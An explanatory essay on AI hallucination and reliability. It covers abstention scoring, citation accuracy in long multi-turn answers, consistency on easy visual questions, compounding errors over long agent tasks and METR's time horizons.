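Google's record is harder to dismiss, because the company cut its errors by almost 90% in a year without losing accuracy. The record doesn't show whether Google applied known methods it had neglected or found better ones, and only the first would support the claim that the problem was easy all along.

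Incentives changed during the same year. The Intelligence Index didn't include the AA-Omniscience test when the test launched, but Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed it as part of the index by September 2026. Accuracy on the test now makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the conditional hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A model with GPT-5.5's conditional rate of 86% and the 57% accuracy Artificial Analysis reported for it in April earns 5.7 + 0.7 = 6.4 points out of a possible 15. If greater caution lowered its accuracy to 50% and its conditional rate to 20%, it would earn 5.0 + 4.0 = 9.0.

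A prominent leaderboard has started to reward abstention, as OpenAI wanted, and at least one company's errors have since fallen sharply. People who think scoring was the obstacle predicted this sequence, but the timing may be a coincidence. Other developers seem to have responded more slowly or cared less about the index, given the high error rates reported for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in June.

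### What low error rates cost in abstentions

A model can easily get a low conditional rate by declining nearly every question. In September 2026, the model with the lowest rate, 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about one billion parameters. A model that small can't know much about 42 specialist topics. It must have declined, or at best partly answered, 99% of the questions it didn't get right.

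Claude 4.5 Haiku is a less extreme case. Its conditional rate at launch was 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5, and Jackson and colleagues class it as more reliable than similarly accurate models. But when Haiku answered, it was right only about 42% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5. Users benefited from seeing far fewer wrong answers in total, but they had no more reason to trust the answers they got. Gemini 4 Carbon improved on both measures.

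Some models' caution seems to be partly a general reluctance to answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on questions about terms and entities that don't exist. Hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3, but the models that most often declined these questions also tended to decline more questions about real things. *KGHaluBench* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini each declined about half of its questions, and describes this as a severe limit on their usefulness.

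*PhantomBench* also offers a hint that models could avoid some of the errors without such reluctance. Models hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether a made-up thing existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. In some cases, then, a model can apparently recognize that a term is invented but will still define it when asked.

The November results give a rough idea of how many right answers leading models lose by avoiding wrong ones. Compared with Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 9 fewer right answers per 100 questions and about 17 fewer wrong ones. Argon gave roughly 10 to 14 fewer right answers than Carbon but only about 2 fewer wrong ones. Choosing Argon over Carbon for questions like these makes sense only if a wrong answer does about five times as much harm as a right one does good. The models may also differ in how much they know, so caution may not explain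 all of the missing right answers. But we would expect this pattern if avoiding the last few errors means losing more right answers per error than avoiding the first ones.

### Long answers and the effect of web search

All of these results concern questions that can be answered in a few words. People also ask for explanations, legal analysis and working code, and they ask follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in such conversations. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation has three turns. The prompt requires the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

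A judging system then extracts individual claims, searches the web for the cited sources and reads them in full where it can, including PDFs. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support what the model wrote. For programming, it marks an entire answer as hallucinated if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. These are the results for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search:

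| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average error rate, but Opus did slightly worse at programming with search, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases with search.

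The figures overstate how often the models made false statements. A true statement counts as hallucinated if the model cites a source that doesn't support it, and a model without search has to produce its citations from memory. The judge is also imperfect. Its decisions matched those of two human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether a source was genuine, but only 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Still, someone who asks for sources wants to rely on them, so a claim with a misleading citation is a failure even when the claim is true.

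Models were much better at citing real sources than at reporting accurately what those sources say. For research questions, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the reference itself was wrong. Subtracting that rate from the total error rate gives the share of claims that cited a real source but misreported it.

| Research questions | Source wrong or invented | Real source, unsupported claim |
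|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |

Search eliminated most of GPT-5.2's invented sources but barely reduced its misreporting of real ones. This may make its answers more dangerous to a hurried reader, who clicks a link, sees a real paper and assumes the claim is right. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly cites the SimpleQA paper but claims that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although its designers wanted answers that don't change over time.

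Fan and colleagues suggest that part of this occurs because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT more often cited research papers, while Claude more often cited encyclopedias, whose text a model can read directly. If they are right, better tools for opening documents would remove many of these errors without any improvement to the models. Fan and colleagues consider this kind of failure easier to fix than errors about obscure facts, which they expect to remain difficult because new obscure facts keep appearing.

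A separate experiment used 350 short questions, some about artworks and papers that the researchers had invented and others about real but little-known ones. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and hallucinate about the real ones. This resembles Anthropic's finding that a familiar name could switch off the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models may have seen the little-known titles just enough in training to prompt a guess, whereas they had nothing to recognize in the invented ones.

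In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns of a conversation, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. In programming, the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

### Whether progress on short questions carries over

Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest conditional rates on AA-Omniscience at launch, and GPT-5 had one of the higher ones. On HalluHard the order was reversed, with Haiku hallucinating 79.5% of the time and GPT-5 with thinking 64.8%. Haiku's tendency to abstain on short questions, where the prompt said that abstaining was better than a wrong answer, evidently didn't prevent it from making unsupported claims when someone asked for a full explanation with sources. Okumura similarly found that models dropped their warnings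 about causation as soon as a user wanted practical advice.

Within each company's range, more capable models did better on HalluHard. The average hallucination rate for OpenAI's models fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2, all without extended thinking. Turning on extended thinking reduced GPT-5.2's rate to 53.8%, but more thinking didn't reliably help. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, while Opus 4.5's rate hardly changed. Models that reasoned more also tended to write longer answers, which contained more claims that could be wrong.

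Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 models had hallucination rates of around 1% on LongFact, even without web search. LongFact asks for long answers about well-documented topics, so length alone can't explain the unreliable answers on HalluHard, which asks about more specialized material and requires a source for each claim. On SimpleQA's short questions, GPT-5 with thinking and web search reached 95.1% accuracy, close to the maximum that errors in the test allow. A company can therefore report almost any rate between 1% and 80% for similar models by choosing the test.

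*HalluHard*'s results stop with models from late 2025, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. OpenAI's reported halving of false claims between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant suggests that longer answers are improving too. *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models on artificial worlds whose facts the researchers control, found no such progress on its hardest grid-based tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both with thinking switched on, hallucinated on 17.1% and 17.8% of them, compared with 15.5% for the older o3. The researchers selected these tasks because at least five models did badly on them, which makes progress harder to see. Even so, the models' much greater knowledge of the real world by 2026 did not help them in worlds invented for the test.

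Scoring of long tasks has also begun to change. Artificial Analysis runs a test in which AI agents draft legal documents. By November 2026, the new version of the test gave no credit to any draft with a material hallucination, even if the draft met every other requirement. To score well, developers will have to make their models report real sources correctly, and models don't learn to do that by learning to decline short questions.

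## Consistency on easy tasks and success on long ones

Even a model that said "I don't know" at exactly the right moments could still be unreliable. Some tasks are so easy that declining them is a failure, and others have so many steps that a small chance of error at each one could ruin the result. If such failures are common, better abstention would solve only part of the problem.

### The same easy question, sixteen times

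Google DeepMind released a test of easy questions on 24 November 2026. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 18 models on 544 such prompts, arranged in 136 families of four. Each family has a first prompt and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout but not its logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). The researchers ran every prompt six times, without web search or code.

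The main score is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. Six runs of each prompt are enough to estimate this. If a model gets five of the six right, only a third of the possible sets of four runs leave out the wrong answer, so the prompt counts as one-third under the usual method.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough. On whole families they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal identifies the leader as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on whole families. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6% on whole families.

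Astra's success rate on a single try was 97.8%. If its errors were independent, it would have answered all 16 questions correctly in only about 70% of families (0.978^16). It did so in 92.4% of them, which means that its errors cluster in the same families.

Four tries at each of 544 prompts make 2,176 answers, and at a 2.2% error rate about 48 of them would be wrong. If each wrong answer fell in a different family, 48 of the 136 families would contain an error. Astra's score corresponds to only about ten families with errors, so those families must average four or five wrong answers each.

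Clustering helps developers because they can look for the few kinds of question that cause most failures. But it weakens the popular safeguard of asking three times and taking the majority answer. If every answer had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong only about 0.14% of the time. But on a question that a model gets right just 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35%.

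Most of the remaining failures involve images. Kelly and colleagues classify 73% of wrong answers as failures of visual perception. Faisal's finer breakdown attributes 31% of wrong answers to misjudged positions, directions or paths, and 23% to miscounted objects. Extra reasoning before answering helped far less with images than with text and symbols. This would be expected if the model misread the picture, since a model that missed one of five mugs won't find it by reasoning longer about the other four.

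### How easy the easy questions are

These scores don't estimate how often a model fails at everyday questions, because the researchers chose questions that models had failed. They began with mistakes people had shared on social media. They added a new question only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. The same models would presumably do better on a random sample of easy questions.

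People also get some of these questions wrong. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each family's original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Astra scored higher, at 97.8%, even though the three-out-of-four rule removed questions that people found hard. People's mistakes may be of a different kind, such as slips of attention that they would correct on a second look. But the raters' results make it difficult to argue that Astra lacks a basic competence that every person has.

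Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* claims "significant progress" on the test over the previous six months. The claim is plausible, but part of any improvement on questions chosen in this way comes from luck. A model that failed once in four tries may have been unlucky, and it would tend to do better the next time even if it had not changed. Google is also asking the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong. If it keeps replacing solved questions with unsolved ones, the test will be useful to developers but will always contain questions that models fail, however good they become.

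A model that is good at abstaining does not necessarily do well on Humanity's First Exam. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon leads AA-Omniscience, the factual test that penalizes wrong answers. Yet Faisal reports that it scored 80.5% on families in Humanity's First Exam, the lowest among the five leaders. Humanity's First Exam includes pictures and AA-Omniscience does not, so the contrast may be mostly due to the model's ability to read images.

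The results also complicate the finding by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton that smaller AI agents were often as consistent as larger ones. On Humanity's First Exam, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ran from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst. The studies disagree partly because they define consistency differently. An agent that fails every time gets full marks on the Princeton measure, while Kelly and colleagues give credit only for right answers, which favors more accurate models. The tasks are also very different, since handling a customer's refund takes many decisions in a row and counting mugs takes only one.

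### Answers that change from day to day

People who ask a chatbot a question once may get a different answer from the one a neighbor got the day before. For its October 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and checked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

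Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency only "in a handful of cases". The chatbots repeatedly gave outdated information, and several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it.

TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish broadcaster's account of the report, gives examples. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots said 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. In mid-September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. To calculate how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026, Gemini subtracted July's 2,316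 arrivals from a running total of 14,526. The subtraction was right, but the total included 1 August, so the answer was wrong.

A chatbot that can search the web should change its answer when better information appears. In an earlier trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims before and after it published articles correcting them. Some chatbots changed their answers within days, often citing the articles. The football question is a fairer test of consistency because the right answer stayed the same for all ten weeks. Even there, an outsider can't tell whether an answer changed because the model varied, the search returned different pages or the company changed the product.

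Better tools could help in cases like these, as could models that are better at declining to answer when unsure. Chris Morris, who runs Full Fact, told reporters that chatbots sound equally confident whether their answers are right or out of date, and he wants them to check live official sources for facts that change. A search would have shown who was prime minister, but it would not have fixed Gemini's calculation, which already started from a recent official figure.

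### When errors multiply

The best-known argument that language models will fail at long tasks rests on a simple formula. If a task has n steps, and each step independently has probability p of being right, the chance that all are right is pⁿ. With 99% success per step, a model completes ten steps without error about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37% of the time.

In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied this to the tokens a model writes. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. At one fatal error per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer would almost never be right. LeCun concluded that developers couldn't fix this without redesigning the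 models.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that an answer can never recover from a wrong token. Since 2023, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning, in which a false start is often harmless because the model can notice it and try something else. GPT-5.5 Instant did this when it reversed its first verdict in OpenAI's algebra example. Kirichenko and colleagues found that longer reasoning generally made models more accurate on questions that have an answer. If every extra token carried the same risk of an irreversible error, longer reasoning should have made them less accurate.

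If a model corrects a share r of its errors before they do damage, the chance of a lasting error at each step in the formula falls from e to e(1 − r). The table uses e = 1%.

| Steps | No repair | Nine errors in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

A model that repairs nine in ten of its errors can handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, but its success still declines exponentially with task length. To avoid that decline, its rate of unrepaired errors per step would have to fall as tasks get longer, for instance because a final check of the whole result catches the errors that earlier checks missed.

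How much a check helps depends on how accurate the checker is. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) assigns two error rates to a model that judges other outputs: how often it accepts a wrong one and how often it rejects a right one. In the paper's example, GPT-4, a model from 2023, planned how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and only 40 of its first 100 plans were valid.

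Suppose a checker reviews those plans, accepting 10% of the bad ones and rejecting 20% of the good ones. It passes 32 good plans and 6 bad ones, so 84% of the plans it passes are valid. If it accepts half of the bad plans instead, 30 of them get through and the share of valid plans falls to 52%. A company therefore couldn't predict either result from the model's planning ability alone.

False rejections matter more when most steps are right. In a hundred steps with one real error, a checker that wrongly rejects 5% of good steps will raise about five false alarms. If the model can redo the rejected steps, the false alarms only add time. If a person has to review every rejected step, she will spend most of her effort on steps that were correct.

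A model is also bad at catching errors it makes every time, because it will probably accept the same false statement when it checks its own work. Outside checks don't have this weakness. A programmer's tests either pass or fail, and a proof checker accepts only steps that follow from the rules of logic. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Long arguments of this kind are possible because a program can check each line. No such program exists for legal advice or business strategy, so success in mathematics and code may be weak evidence of success on long tasks in those fields.

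### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures how task length affects success. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time a person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

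On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. METR has since revised its tasks and newer models have come out, so these figures are more useful for showing the gap between the two horizons than for estimating how long a current model can work.

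Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had proposed a simple model of such results in 2025. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, as measured in human working time. Success then halves at regular intervals, like the radioactivity of a decaying sample, and

success rate = 2^(−t/T)

where t is the length of the task and T is the 50% horizon. This is the multiplying-errors formula with minutes in place of steps. Setting the success rate at 0.8 gives t = 0.32 × T. For Opus 4.5, with T at 289 minutes, the 80% horizon should be about 93 minutes, more than three times what METR measured.

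The mismatch supports either side of the dispute. The model's 50% horizon is 289 minutes, but it fails a fifth of the time on tasks of about 27 minutes, so it is less dependable on short tasks than the headline figure suggests. At the same time, if errors accumulated at a constant rate, as Ord's model assumes, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of only about 84 minutes. The measured horizon is more than three times that, so errors accumulated more slowly than Ord's model predicts.

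One explanation is that Opus 4.5 repaired many of its errors on long tasks. Another is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how well they suit the model. Suppose its success rate halves with every 18 hours of task length on 60% of tasks, and with every 29 minutes on the other 40%. Overall, it would succeed on about 80% of tasks that take 27 minutes and 50% of those that take 289 minutes, as METR found. So errors could compound at a constant rate within each kind of task even though the overall success rate falls steeply at first and then levels off.

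If the second explanation is right, the failures on long tasks cluster much as they do on Humanity's First Exam. A user who could tell the two kinds of task apart could safely delegate one kind for hours, but the other for barely ten minutes. Abstention would then be very useful after all, provided the agent could recognize unsuitable tasks before starting them. The Princeton results are discouraging because the stated confidence of some of the newest agents was worse at distinguishing success from failure on GAIA's research tasks.

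The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. The table extends both curves for Opus 4.5 to stricter standards. METR's own curve is a logistic in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task doubles in length.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve through METR's two figures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
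| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

The last row is too hard to verify to be taken literally. To check it, METR would need hundreds of very short tasks with almost no faults, since a few badly written tasks would cause more failures than the model's real mistakes. But the 90% and 99% rows are the ones that matter to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised, and a model with a longer 50% horizon isn't always more dependable on shorter tasks. METR had recently measured an 80% horizon of 32 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, slightly longer than Opus 4.5's, although Opus 4.5 had the longer 50% horizon.

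### What another nine costs

Engineers often count reliability in nines: 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine cuts failures to a tenth. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead the AI team for Tesla's driver-assistance software, told Patel in October 2025 that every nine takes the same amount of work. He said his team had added two or three nines in about five years. If he is right, most of the work remains when a model succeeds 90% of the time in a demonstration.

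A count of nines means little without a unit. Three nines of reliability per step gives only one nine for a hundred-step task, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 90%. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per hundred million miles, which is eight nines per mile but far fewer nines per year of driving. Requiring five nines for a model to be useful sets a very different standard depending on whether they are counted per word, per answer or per working day.

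Whether each additional nine of reliability takes the same effort also depends on how failures are divided among causes. Suppose every cause takes equal effort to fix and developers fix the most common ones first.

| Pattern of causes | Fixes for the first 90% of failures | Further fixes to reach 99% | Further fixes to reach 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equally common causes | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| Each cause half as common as the one before | 4 | 3 | 3 |
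| Long tail: 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 of failures and so on | 9 | 90 | 900 |

Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work holds in the second row. In the first row, each nine takes less work than the last, and in the third, each takes ten times as much. The rule is therefore one of several possibilities, not a general law of engineering.

Humanity's First Exam looks closer to the second row than to the third, because misjudged positions and miscounted objects account for more than half of the wrong answers. But "miscounting objects" may cover hundreds of separate causes. And even if developers eliminated every visual error, they would remove only 73% of the failures, short of the 90% needed to add one nine of reliability. Factual recall looks more like the long tail, because each obscure fact is a separate gap and training a model on one doesn't help with the next. Abstention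 offers the most here, since a model that can detect a gap can decline to answer.

METR's results seem to support Karpathy if effort is measured in time, but less clearly if it is measured in spending. If the chance of error is the same at every step, a model with one more nine of reliability per step can handle tasks ten times as long, which is about 3.3 doublings. Time horizons have doubled at fairly regular or shortening intervals since 2019, so each extra nine would have taken about as long as the last, or less. But companies spent far more on each generation of models over those years, so a nine that took no longer than the last could still have required much more money and computing power.

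Self-driving cars, Sutskever's comparison, are the usual warning that reliability can take longer than expected. Google began its project in 2009, but its successor, Waymo, did not offer driverless rides to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix. It has since expanded to several other American cities. Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. Driverless cars arrived late, but anyone who concluded from the missed deadlines of the 2010s that they would never arrive was wrong.

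Waymo succeeded partly by limiting the situations its cars have to handle and giving them safe ways to stop or get help. The cars stay within areas that the company has chosen and mapped, can pull over when something goes wrong, and can request guidance from a remote employee when a situation is confusing. A business that uses a language model to sort invoices can do much the same by restricting the model to invoices and sending the doubtful ones to a clerk. The developer of a general chatbot can't do this, because users expect to ask it about anything.
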